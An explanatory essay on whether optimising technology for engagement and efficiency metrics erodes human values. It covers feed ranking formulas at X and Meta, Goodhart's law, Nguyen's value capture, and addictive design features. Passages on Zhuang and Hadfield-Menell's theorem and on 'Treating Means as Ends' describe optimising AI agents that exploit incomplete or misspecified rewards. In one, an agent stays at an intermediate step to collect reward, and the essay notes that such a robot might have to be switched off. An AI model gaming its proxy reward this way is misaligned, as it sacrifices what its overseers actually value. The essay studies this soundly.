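# Whether optimising technology for engagement and efficiency displaces human values

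## How firms use engagement and efficiency metrics, and what the dispute is about

Technology firms use metrics to manage many of their products. Social media companies track engagement, meaning user activity such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. Warehouses, hospitals and call centres more often track efficiency metrics, which compare output with the time, labour or money used, such as items packed per hour or cost per patient. Both kinds of metric are proxies, measurable quantities that firms use in place of goals that are hard to measure, such as whether a product makes its customers better off.

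Critics argue that firms which optimise engagement and efficiency metrics undermine human values, including wellbeing, honest information, safety and people's control over their own time. Some opponents of this argument, known here as the displacement claim, think the critics mistake ordinary business decisions for attempts to exploit the public. Others think the critics overlook conflicts among the things people value. For example, a shopper wants a parcel tomorrow while the packer wants a slower shift, and no metric will satisfy both.

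### Steering by a number

Suppose the managers of a video app tell a team to raise average viewing time by 2% this quarter (the figures here are invented). The team lists possible changes, such as larger thumbnails or a notification at seven in the evening. It chooses among them by running A/B tests, experiments that give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare the results. To test the notification, the team sends it to half a million users and compares their viewing time with that of half a million who don't get it. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference too big to be luck must come from the notification. If the first group watches 30.3 minutes a day and the second 30.0, the team keeps the notification and tests the next idea.

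A team can keep a notification that raises viewing time without knowing why it works. Each gain is small, but after a few hundred tests the product has changed a lot, in whatever ways raise viewing time. The team's decisions do not reflect effects it did not measure, such as lost sleep, or effects that take a year to appear if the test ran for two weeks. A careful team also tracks complaints or uninstalls and rejects changes that make them worse, so the result depends heavily on which measures the team chooses.

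Cooper and Arnao, two researchers at Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, say that the large social media platforms track what users do and use experiments to revise their designs to hold attention. They say the platforms do this for advertising, because user actions are a reliable sign of attention and more attention gives the platforms more advertising to sell.

### How a feed ranks posts

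Engagement-based ranking orders content by each user's predicted likelihood of interacting with it. Cooper and Arnao call it the dominant way of building social media feeds and name Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok as examples.

X has published an unusual amount of detail about its version. As X (2026) explains in the notes to its public code, the system first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and removes duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A machine-learning model then takes in the user's history and predicts, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, linger over it, block its author, report it, and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

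score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Here is a small case with invented numbers, in which a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 2% | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Post B | 20% | 0.5% | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |

A ranks first, although the user is twice as likely to like B. The user is 10 percentage points more likely to like B but 1.5 points more likely to reply to A, so A ranks first whenever a reply is given more than about 6.7 times the weight of a like. Someone at the firm has to choose that ratio. A reply adds the same amount to the score whether it is a thank-you or an insult.

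The real ratio at X has been close to the invented one. In August 2026 the company released its working weights, and Social Media Today listed the main ones from a reporter's reading of the code: 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link to share it. With those weights, A would score 0.15 and B 0.125. Some strong reactions lower a post's score: −31 for blocking the author, −43 for tapping "not interested", −59 for muting and −234 for a report. A predicted 0.1% chance that the user would report post A would subtract 0.234 and push its score below zero.

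JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, explains that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not the likes or reports a post has already collected. A rumour that one report cancels 468 likes, based on dividing 234 by 0.5, was therefore wrong. Reports are also very rare, so they need a large weight to affect the ranking at all. After adding up the weighted predictions, the system adjusts the scores further. For example, the second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%. The whole process reduces a few thousand candidates to about 35 posts on the screen.

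X keeps changing the weights. Mick, a user who read the latest code, reports in *X AI Algorithm Update* that by December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. If an ordinary reply still weighs 5, which seems likely, A's lead over B has shrunk to almost nothing (0.171 against 0.167), even though what the user enjoys hasn't changed. Mick also found that X now labels posts that fish for replies and that its code can leave predicted replies out of those posts' scores, but could not confirm that this exclusion was switched on. Fishing for replies is a small example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become a worse measure once it becomes a target.

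Firms also choose which actions to predict. In 2023 X, then called Twitter, became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reviewed it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* He was pleased that it seemed to leave out "dwell", the time a user spends paused on a post, because people can't help staring at some trashy things they would never choose to share. X's formula now does include dwell time. In August its weight was only 0.004 per predicted second, so 125 predicted seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. But in October 2026 Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported. Completed reading may well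 be a better sign of interest than a like, but using it may also bring back the problem that worried Narayanan.

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a similar sequence for Facebook, in which a lightweight model picks out roughly 500 posts, other models make predictions about them, and the system sorts them by a "relevance score". Besides predicting clicks and likes, Meta surveys people on whether a post was "worth your time", uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile, and reduces the distribution of posts that it predicts are problematic, according to its *Ranking and Content*. Cooper and Arnao accept that platforms use surveys but say these platforms rely far more on predicted engagement, because it yields so much more data.

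The metrics a firm wants to raise can differ from those in its feed's formula, as they do at TikTok. Cooper and Arnao report that the company's two key metrics are time spent in the app and continued use over the longer run, while the system predicts likes, comments and viewing. Some of those predictions draw on other people's behaviour. TikTok explains that if another user has engaged with two of the same videos as you, the system may predict that you will also engage with a third from that user's history. A firm can connect the two sets of metrics through A/B tests, in which it tries new weights in the formula on some users and keeps them if those users stay longer or come back more often.

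### Efficiency at work

Firms apply the same routine to labour. Managers at a hypothetical warehouse expect each packer to handle 100 items an hour. They try a new shelf layout in one half of the building, see the rate there rise to 106, and extend the layout to the other half. The gain may come from shorter walks, in which case everyone benefits, or from packers skipping breaks or lifting badly. The hourly rate is 106 either way, so managers would need a separate count of injuries or of staff leaving to tell the two cases apart.

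An engagement metric records something users chose to do, whereas items per hour records what packers produce under instruction, so it carries much less information about what they want. Someone defending an items-per-hour target therefore needs other evidence that it gives people what they want, such as the wage the packers accepted or the cheaper, faster parcels that customers get.

### What "human values" may mean

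Engagement data are evidence of revealed preference, which is what an observer infers a person wants from what the person does. Cooper and Arnao illustrate the weakness of such evidence with a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest was eating on impulse and had been hoping to eat better. They argue that a feed that ranks by impulsive clicks makes the same mistake as the host.

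Critics who say that a metric has displaced "human values" may mean any of four things by that phrase. Someone who watches short videos until one in the morning can serve as an example.

- Their **stated preference** is what they say they want when asked. A survey in the feed might well get the answer that the videos were worth watching.
- Their **reflective preference** is what they would want after considering the matter. Thinking over how they'd like to spend their evenings, they might wish they had stopped at eleven.
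- Their **wellbeing** is how well their life is going for them. Lost sleep can damage it even if they would make the same choice again.
- **The interests of other people and society** cover everybody else. If one of the videos spread a false rumour about a neighbour, the neighbour has a complaint however much the viewer enjoyed it.

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Adding surveys to a firm's ranking brings the feed closer to users' stated preferences, but it doesn't help the neighbour if viewers say the rumour was worth their time. Putting wellbeing first may mean overriding what people say they want, which many will call paternalism.

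### Three claims under one name

The displacement claim also comes in three strengths, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Metrics diverge from values.** Sometimes the number goes up while the thing people care about does not. Surveys set beside behavioural data can show this.
2. **Optimising the metrics makes matters worse.** This says that people or society end up worse off than they otherwise would have been, so it needs a comparison. Worse than a feed in order of time? Worse than the same feed with different weights, or no feed at all? Experiments are the best evidence, and their answer can depend on which alternative the researchers pick.
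3. **Firms know this, or intend it.** Here the evidence is internal research, emails and testimony. Knowing and intending are different as well. A company might learn that a feature costs teenagers sleep and keep it for the revenue, without wanting anyone to sleep less.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on their personal values, using a standard scale of 19 values, and compared each user's feed of followed accounts with the feed that X's algorithm selects. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that fitted them. This is good evidence for the weakest claim, that the algorithm's choices diverge from users' values, at least as users report them. It does not show whether the users were worse off, since people can have reasons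 to read things they disagree with, or what anyone at X intended. Epstein said the paper was not a finger-pointing exercise.

The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* acknowledges that algorithmic feeds have some negative effects, but warns that regulating them too much risks government control over the flow of information.

### Where the claim comes from

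The concern that pursuing efficiency can displace human values, even when nobody means harm, is older than the computer. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished an economy's formal rationality, the extent to which it runs on numerical calculation, from its substantive rationality, how well it provides for people as judged by some set of ultimate values. An economy can do well on the first and badly on the second. The French thinker Jacques Ellul went further in *The Technological Society* (1954), arguing that the search for the most efficient method had spread to every field of life and become self-sustaining, because once a more efficient method exists, people feel they have no choice but to adopt it.

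Tristan Harris, who had worked on design ethics at Google, shifted attention to designers. In a 2016 essay, "How Technology Hijacks People's Minds", Harris described how consumer internet products raise engagement by exploiting people's need for social approval, their sense of social obligation and their weakness for rewards like those of a slot machine. Griffith (2016), in *Why Does the Consumer Internet Prey on Our Time?*, found the case compelling and noted that users were then spending an average of 50 minutes a day on Facebook and its Messenger app. Griffith raised the objection that people who dislike these services are free not to use them, but answered that it is impractical to give up email or the messaging app that all your friends use.

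James Williams, another former Google employee and Harris's partner in the campaign Time Well Spent, turned the complaint into a philosophical argument in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018). Williams pointed out that nobody's goals in life include spending more time on a website, yet firms set such goals for products that people rely on all day. He worried less about the lost time than about how constant distraction can keep people from living by their longer-term goals, and eventually from working out which goals are worth having. If he is right, reflective preference is a less reliable standard than it seems, because the products under dispute may affect people's ability to reflect.

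## The case that metrics crowd out values without anyone intending it

A firm can unintentionally displace values it would have liked to keep. The blogger noahmacca argues in *Tech's Optimization Power* that technology companies are much better at optimising metrics than at choosing them, and that they do not set out to waste anyone's time. For example, a team raises viewing time to meet its target and its manager rewards it, but users lose sleep because nobody's target included sleep. If this is right, critics can argue that metrics do harm without proving that anyone at the firm knew about the harm or intended it.

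### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it to control the economy. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target.

Goodhart's law doesn't explain why measures fail. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms of failure, all of which could affect a video app whose team wants viewers to enjoy themselves but measures viewing time.

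- Part of any measure is noise. The videos with the longest viewing times include good ones and ones that kept playing after the viewer fell asleep, so a team that promotes the top scorers promotes some of each.
- A link that holds in the ordinary range can break at the extremes. Someone who goes from ten minutes a day to thirty has probably found something they like, but that tells us little about someone who goes from five hours to seven.
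- The measure and the goal can rise together without the measure causing the goal. People who enjoy the app open it more often. Sending notifications so that they open it more often needn't make them enjoy it more.
- Other people learn what the measure is and work to it, like the users on X who fish for replies.

### A worked example

Even a metric that measures one thing perfectly can cause trouble if people also care about something else. Suppose x is viewing time, y is users' trust, and the product's true value is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Staff time and screen space are limited, so x + y can't exceed 10. The firm's metric is x alone.

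| Stage | x (the metric) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Spare budget used up | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Half of y traded for x | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| All of y traded for x | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

While there is budget to spare, the metric and the true value rise together, and anyone who checked would conclude that the metric was working. Once it reaches (8, 2), the firm can raise x only by taking from y. Because y is already scarce, losing a unit of it lowers the true value more than gaining a unit of x raises it, so the true value falls while the metric keeps climbing. The firm never gets close to the best possible split, (5, 5), which has a value of 4.47.

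The end is worse than the middle but better than the start, so evidence that the firm optimised too far may not be evidence that it did net harm. If the firm had begun at (3, 3), with a value of 3.46, the same process would have ended at the same (10, 0) and left everyone worse off. Two people could therefore agree about everything a platform did and still disagree about whether it did harm, because they compare the result with different starting points.

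### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that optimises only some of them. The "robot" can be any optimiser, such as a product team running A/B tests.

The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. The person's utility, U(s), is continuous and rises with every attribute. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so past some point more of one thing means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy is any continuous function that rises with each of J attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible.

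Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could trade a little of it for a counted attribute and raise the proxy further, so the process would not have settled. This is what happened to y at (10, 0). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the result may not be bad, depending on how bad the floor is.

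Their second theorem is about harm. Pick any level of utility, u, however low. Optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below u (or at least no higher than u) if two conditions hold:

1. The set of states that are both possible and at least as good as u is compact. Loosely, this means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
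2. At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The proof starts with all the possible states whose utility is at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. Moving a little from an omitted attribute to a counted one in that state produces another possible state with a higher proxy score. The new state can't belong to the original set, so its utility must be below u. The robot keeps raising the proxy score until it is that high. The proof needs the low floor to ensure that the omitted attribute can still be reduced.

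Compactness follows largely from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some technical assumptions, it holds when the benefit of another unit of each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Many things that people value probably have diminishing returns of this kind.

In the worked example, the damage is limited because y cannot fall below zero. Suppose instead that y could go negative as users came to distrust the firm, and that each unit of distrust reduced value by one unit. Then (12, −2) would be possible, with a value of 3.46 − 2 = 1.46. This is well below the starting value, and further optimisation would lower it without limit.

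Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a recommender system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and they start from a random or chronological feed with plenty of diversity and wellbeing. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and wellbeing is extremely hard. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and every other pair of attributes also ends in a loss. The functions are made up, so the example can't show how far along that curve any real platform is.

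### When the conditions fail

The theorem doesn't establish how soon the true value starts to fall. A firm might run a few hundred tests and stop while it is still rising.

In the model, the robot can also reduce y without affecting x, except by freeing up budget. But real users who stop trusting a product may leave, which lowers viewing time. A firm that tracks whether people still use its product a year later indirectly measures some of their trust. This partly protects values whose loss drives users away, but it doesn't protect the neighbour who is the subject of a false rumour, because the neighbour's suffering doesn't make viewers leave.

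Side limits can prevent the damage altogether. If the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. A rule that y must stay at 2 would make the firm in the example stop at (8, 2). Careful product teams do something similar when they reject changes that increase complaints. But this requires knowing which attributes to protect, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the omitted ones are presumably numerous and unknown.

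The firm can also revise its target. At (8, 2), a small increase in y is worth twice as much as the same increase in x, so a manager who noticed this could make y the target for a while and bring the product to (5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly switching to whatever matters most at the moment leads to steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. Without the first condition, the robot could destroy a lot of y for slightly more x before anyone intervened, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once.

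Firms do revise their targets, as Facebook did when it changed its ranking in 2018, and many rank by several objectives at once. A longer list leaves less out, but the theorem covers every incomplete list. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether someone with the power to change the target notices what is being lost and cares about it. In the model, the person cares about y and failed to mention it. A firm that wants only revenue doesn't have that reason to change its target. The model also has only one utility function, so it doesn't cover conflicts between people, such as the shopper and the packer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave how to combine several people's preferences to future work.

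Besides omission, a proxy can go badly wrong by giving some credit to a mere step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines such proxies. In its main example, an agent can repeatedly collect a twentieth of the full reward by staying at the intermediate step. Reaching the goal earns the full reward once, followed by a very long wait, so an agent that maximises its average reward never leaves the step.

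A dating app could have the same problem. Say it scores a lasting relationship at 20 points and a week of promising matches at 1. A couple who meet and leave the app for four years average about 0.1 points a week, while a user who keeps matching and never settles down earns 1. The designers wanted lasting relationships and gave them twenty times the weight, but the app still scores highest when nobody finds a partner.

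### Value capture

In these models people's values stay fixed while an optimiser pursues the wrong thing. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that metrics can change the values themselves. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes three stages:

1. A person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or is still working them out.
2. They enter a setting, often an institution, that offers an explicit version of those values, usually simplified and often in numbers.
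3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

Nguyen tells of a relative who went on a long-planned European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but followed the step count because it was clearer than anything competing with it.

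Capture can also leave a person's stated values unchanged. An academic may sincerely say for a whole career that truth is what matters, while judging each article by its citations and choosing the next topic accordingly. Nguyen calls this "application capture", and a survey of the academic's values would not detect it.

In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen calls the distance between what a metric measures and what matters "the Gap". A like on Twitter counts the same whether the reader chuckled for a second or was deeply shaken. Likes also mostly record first reactions, so a post that annoys you at first but changes your mind a week later will probably never get one.

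Explaining what is wrong with value capture is harder than it looks. People buy step counters because they want the motivation, and everyone gets values from parents, friends and teachers. Nguyen once tried to show that value capture violates autonomy, but found that the argument didn't survive these objections. In the 2024 paper, Nguyen argues instead that captured values fit people badly. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, Nguyen says that people try out a goal, notice whether living by it is absorbing or dull, and adjust. As a climber, Nguyen was miserable trying to move up the standard difficulty scale and happy after switching to elegant movement on easier climbs. Someone who takes a metric as given loses the chance to adjust in this way, since a Fitbit user, for example, can't change how the device counts steps.

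### Why crisp numbers win arguments

Much of Nguyen's explanation comes from the historian Theodore Porter. Qualitative judgements are sensitive to context but hard for outsiders to understand. For example, the English hide was the amount of land needed to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only locals could say how big one should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so it tells you less about what the land is worth to a family, but a distant official can add acres up. Large institutions need measures like the acre, even when the people running them mean well.

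Nguyen gives a lightly fictionalised account of how this happens in a meeting. Humanities staff at a university worked together to defend their departments against budget cuts. They needed a few demands that administrators would understand and that a changing cast of representatives could track for years, so they settled on 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would have loved to push for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests too. Nobody at the meeting opposed creativity, but the group left these goals off the list because nobody had a measure of them that could serve as a target.

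On Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), Nguyen recalled asking engineers at a conference on AI art how they defined good art. They said they were using Netflix's data on hours of engagement. When Nguyen objected that this was optimising for addiction, they offered to use any better large-scale measure that anyone could show them. It's a fair reply, and it means that engagement becomes the measure by default whenever the alternative is a judgement that nobody has turned into data.

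Nguyen cites psychological research finding that people are more inclined to believe what they can process easily, and argues that familiar numbers benefit from this. A manager can also use a number to defend a decision to someone who knows nothing about the work. Henderson's commentary on the book, *Value capture is monocropping for the soul*, highlights what Nguyen calls objectivity laundering, in which a tidy result hides the value judgement somebody made in deciding what to measure. For example, people who treat weight as the measure of health have already made a choice about what health is.

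The computer scientist Ben Recht thinks Nguyen attributes too much of this to scale and too little to power. In *Only One Company Makes the Game Monopoly*, Recht (2026) borrows an argument from the anthropologist David Graeber, who held that rules backed by force let the powerful avoid the work of understanding the people below them. In a warehouse, a manager with an hourly rate on a screen never has to think about how a packer's back feels, while the packer has to think constantly about what the manager will do. This can happen without anyone wishing the packer ill. But if Recht is right, a better metric won't help much unless packers can also challenge it.

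### Captured users and captured firms

Users see likes, followers and streaks, while firms also track viewing time. A person who joined Twitter to talk to people and now writes whatever gets likes fits Nguyen's definition of value capture well. But hardly anyone tries to raise their own viewing time. Someone who watches short videos until one in the morning may have the same values as before and be failing to act on them. Value capture is therefore a poor explanation of one of the most common complaints about feeds, that people spend more time on them than they want to.

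People inside the firm see viewing time as a number, and they may well start out wanting to connect friends and end up wanting that number to rise. However, it is easy to mistake a response to incentives for value capture. Nguyen discusses a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the law school rankings published by *US News & World Report*. Schools that had served poor local communities or trained activists dropped those missions to pursue test scores and graduate employment, because donations and applications fell when they slipped in the rankings. Their administrators might have kept their old values and had no choice. But in online discussions, most prospective students seemed to care about the rankings directly, though this evidence is a little ambiguous because employers care about rankings too.

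The same doubt applies to technology firms. By noahmacca's estimate, each 1% fall in usage would cost Facebook $250 million a year in profit, and an executive who defends viewing time for that reason is still pursuing the firm's goal of making a profit. Better evidence of capture would be people chasing a number that brings them no reward. Nguyen takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments became very keen to move up the ranking even though no money or other reward depended on it.

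### Capture or a sensible rule of thumb?

Nobody can consult their deepest values before every decision, and Nguyen accepts that simple targets are useful. In *Score-Keeping and Convergence*, Henderson recalls that he and his wife looked at infant mortality, distance and the availability of doctors when choosing a hospital for a birth. This isn't value capture, because the couple used the numbers to serve a goal they kept in mind. Nguyen's test is whether people can still overrule the number based on the fuller value behind it. A walker in control of a step target, for example, checks after a few months whether it has made them feel better, and drops it if it hasn't.

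The difference between using a metric well and being captured by it can be hard to see. After one of their dogs died, a caller to Science Friday started hiking the Appalachian Trail with the other, then set a target of 300 miles in a year and became "absolutely obsessed" with the spreadsheet. Nguyen called this an ideal use of scoring, because it had made the caller's life richer and the caller knew it. So the test for capture is whether the person endorses the result, not how obsessed they are. But a fully captured person may also endorse it, because their values have changed to match the number.

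Nguyen advises watching for boredom and despair. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* reports that Nguyen went into philosophy for its big strange questions, then became obsessed with journal rankings and ended up writing work that bored even its author. But Nguyen also admits that people whose values have been captured can be wholehearted and energetic, like a businessperson who cares only about money. To call such a person worse off, we have to compare their life with one they never tried. That comparison is hard to test and is the weakest point in the argument.

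Firms are easier to check, because a company that reviews its targets leaves a record. For firms, Nguyen's argument also strengthens the mathematical one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that revising the target can prevent the damage, but where value capture occurs, there is reason to expect that the people in charge won't revise it, because they no longer see the gap between the number and the goal.

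Nguyen sees a place for some shared metrics. Cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating a population needs a common target, but taste in music and reasons for exercising don't. Nguyen therefore proposes "value federalism", in which some values are set at large scale and others stay local or personal. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes the book's answer to how an individual can stop playing by other people's scores: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

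### Thick models of value

Another response is to give institutions a better description of what people care about. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences alone don't provide one. A list of preferences records that someone chose A over B but not why, so a choice made from conviction looks the same as one made from habit, social pressure or addiction. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender system, then daily active users at the company, then quarterly revenue in the market, losing some of its original meaning at each step.

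Economists have tried to make preferences more reliable by excluding choices that people make under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody must then decide which conditions to exclude, and there is no way to decide that from preferences alone. They propose "thick" models, which describe what a value is for and how it relates to other values, without specifying which values people should hold. A thick model of friendship would include some of what makes a friendship real, so it would be harder to mistake compulsive scrolling for connection.

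Their main example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviewed Americans about questions such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The model asked what they would pay attention to in making the choice. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to talk about giving the girl a chance to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations, and 89% thought the process and its outcome fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging about the interviews, but it isn't evidence that a product built on them would serve people better, and Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

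If Nguyen is right, Edelman and colleagues may also face a problem. A description of values has to be standardised to pass from users to companies to regulators, and standardising is what removed the context in the first place. Edelman and colleagues want to go further and have intermediaries pay firms according to how much the firms contribute to customers' flourishing. Firms would then have a reason to game the measure of flourishing, and how to make such a measure resist manipulation is one of the questions they leave open.

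## The case that firms knowingly exploit their users

Many critics think firms know that some features work by getting round people's self-control, see the results in their own data, and keep the features because they make money. In October 2023, 33 US states made this accusation in a joint lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that Meta had built its business on maximising the time young people spent on its platforms, had used psychologically manipulative features to increase that time, and had misled the public about the harm.

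The best-known theory of why a firm would knowingly exploit its users comes from Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist and emeritus professor at Harvard Business School. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff argues that in the early 2000s Google learned to exploit the data about its users that it didn't need for improving its search engine. It used this "behavioural surplus" to predict which adverts people would click, and other firms copied the method. More accurate predictions require more data, so firms want people to use their products more often and in more parts of their lives. Firms can also make predictions more accurate by influencing what people do. Zuboff's example is the phone game Pokémon Go, whose makers charged businesses such as McDonald's for bringing players to their premises.

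Zuboff accuses these firms of "radical indifference", meaning that they don't care whether a post is true or good for its reader as long as they keep collecting data. She doesn't claim that they want to hurt anyone.

The American law professors Richards and Hartzog (2024) think this kind of theory pays too little attention to engagement itself. In *Against Engagement*, they say the word began as a name for a metric and became an ideology in which more is always better. They argue that a high engagement figure then takes the place of ethical judgement. If people use a product a lot, its managers can say that they must want it, and that anyone who objects is being paternalistic. Richards and Hartzog reply that firms can't defend themselves by pointing to choices they have used every available trick to produce.

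### From advertising to exploitation

The critics' argument has four steps:

1. A firm that sells advertising earns more when people give it more attention.
2. Exploiting weak self-control is an effective way to get more attention.
3. Firms can measure which designs do this.
4. A firm that holds back loses attention to its rivals.

An app funded by adverts earns more when people use it for longer. Suppose a video app has a million daily users who each watch for 30 minutes, and it earns half a cent from each advert and shows one every two minutes. It earns $75,000 a day. If viewing rises to 33 minutes, it earns another $7,500 a day, whether people enjoyed the extra three minutes or regretted them. Extra use also produces data. Richards and Hartzog point out that when Facebook added five reactions, such as "Love" and "Angry", to its Like button, it got five more ways to profile its users.

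Economists have a simple model of weak self-control called present bias, in which people give less weight to anything later than the present moment. Suppose one more video at 11 p.m. gives a viewer 3 units of pleasure and 4 units of tiredness the next day, and the viewer gives anything in the future half weight. In the afternoon, both numbers are halved, so the tiredness still outweighs the pleasure and the viewer plans to stop at 11. At 11, only the tiredness is halved, so the viewer compares 3 with 2 and keeps watching, even though their tastes haven't changed. A firm can profit from this change of plan by offering the next video at the moment of temptation and making it awkward to set a limit in advance.

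Competition may then spread the practice. Two apps might each get 20 minutes of a user's typical evening. If one adds autoplay, it gets 30 and the other falls to 15. If both add it, each gets 25. Each app does better with autoplay whatever the other does, so both add it and the user loses ten more minutes. In this example both firms also end up better off, so they have no reason to agree to stop.

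Tristan Harris calls such competition a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". *Pay Attention* (2024) describes a market in which users produce attention, brokers trade it and large platforms consume it. Short video is a real example. Richards and Hartzog note that as TikTok gained a larger share of people's attention, its rivals brought out endless feeds of their own, including Instagram's Reels. This shows that firms copy what holds attention, but not how much of that attention comes from weak self-control and how much from people liking short videos.

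### Persuasive technology

Critics also point out that designers studied how to change behaviour and taught each other the methods. B. J. Fogg founded the Persuasive Technology Lab at Stanford University in 1998, and Harris later studied with him. In Fogg's model, a person does something when they are motivated enough, find it easy enough and receive a prompt, all at the same moment. A designer who wants people to open an app more often can therefore make it more appealing, make it easier to open, or remind them about it.

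Fogg's definition of persuasive technology excluded coercion and deception, and his 2003 book on the subject has a chapter on ethics. But his model has no such limit, and works equally well for getting someone to take their medicine or to check a feed at midnight.

Nir Eyal turned this sort of research into a manual for start-ups. *Hooked* (2014) describes a four-stage loop. A trigger, such as a notification or a moment of boredom, leads to an easy action, such as opening the app. The user gets a reward that varies from one visit to the next, then invests something in the product, such as a post or a new contact. The investment improves the next visit and sets up the next trigger, such as a notification that somebody has replied to the post. After enough loops, boredom alone makes the user open the app.

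Eyal defends the method, though his book's title sounds like a confession. He says that habits can help people exercise or learn, and he tells designers to ask themselves whether they would use the product and whether it materially improves people's lives. He calls someone who answers no to both questions a "dealer". He has also argued that most heavy users aren't addicts and can learn to manage their attention, but that firms have a duty to help the few who are addicted, because firms can see how much each person uses the product.

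Eyal's two questions are sensible, but they leave designers to judge their own work. His point about heavy users supports the critics in one respect, because it assumes that firms can identify some of the people who may be in trouble.

### How the features work

*Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs* draws on a typology by Monge Roffarello and De Russis, who identified 11 designs that exploit psychological vulnerabilities to increase use "against the person's will". Two of these, infinite scroll and autoplay, work mainly by reducing effort. Infinite scroll removes the page end where a reader would have to choose to go on, so the feed continues until the reader decides to stop. Autoplay does the same for video.

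Harris compares these features to an experiment in which people ate 73% more soup from bowls that secretly refilled themselves. The lead researcher later resigned after Cornell University found misconduct in his research, so the experiment is better as an illustration than as evidence. Richards and Hartzog cite Arvind Narayanan, who thinks scrolling explains TikTok's success better than its algorithm does. People will watch some videos that appear in front of them even though they would never click on them.

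Notifications prompt people to return to an app they weren't thinking about, and can interrupt whatever they were doing. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that such designs use up people's attention until they act automatically. Richards and Hartzog cite a Carnegie Mellon study in which students who could receive messages during a test did 20% worse on average than students whose phones were off. This is evidence that notifications distract people, but not that they make people use an app compulsively.

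Variable rewards motivate people to keep checking. If the post comes once a day at nine, nobody has a reason to check the letterbox again at ten. Suppose instead that each refresh of a feed has a one in five chance of showing something good. After ten dull refreshes the chance is still one in five, so the user never reaches an obvious time to give up. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that pigeons pecked persistently when food came after an unpredictable number of pecks, and slot machines pay out on a similar schedule. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* explains that unpredictable rewards activate dopamine processes involved in anticipation and reinforcement, and that repetition may gradually make it harder to stop.

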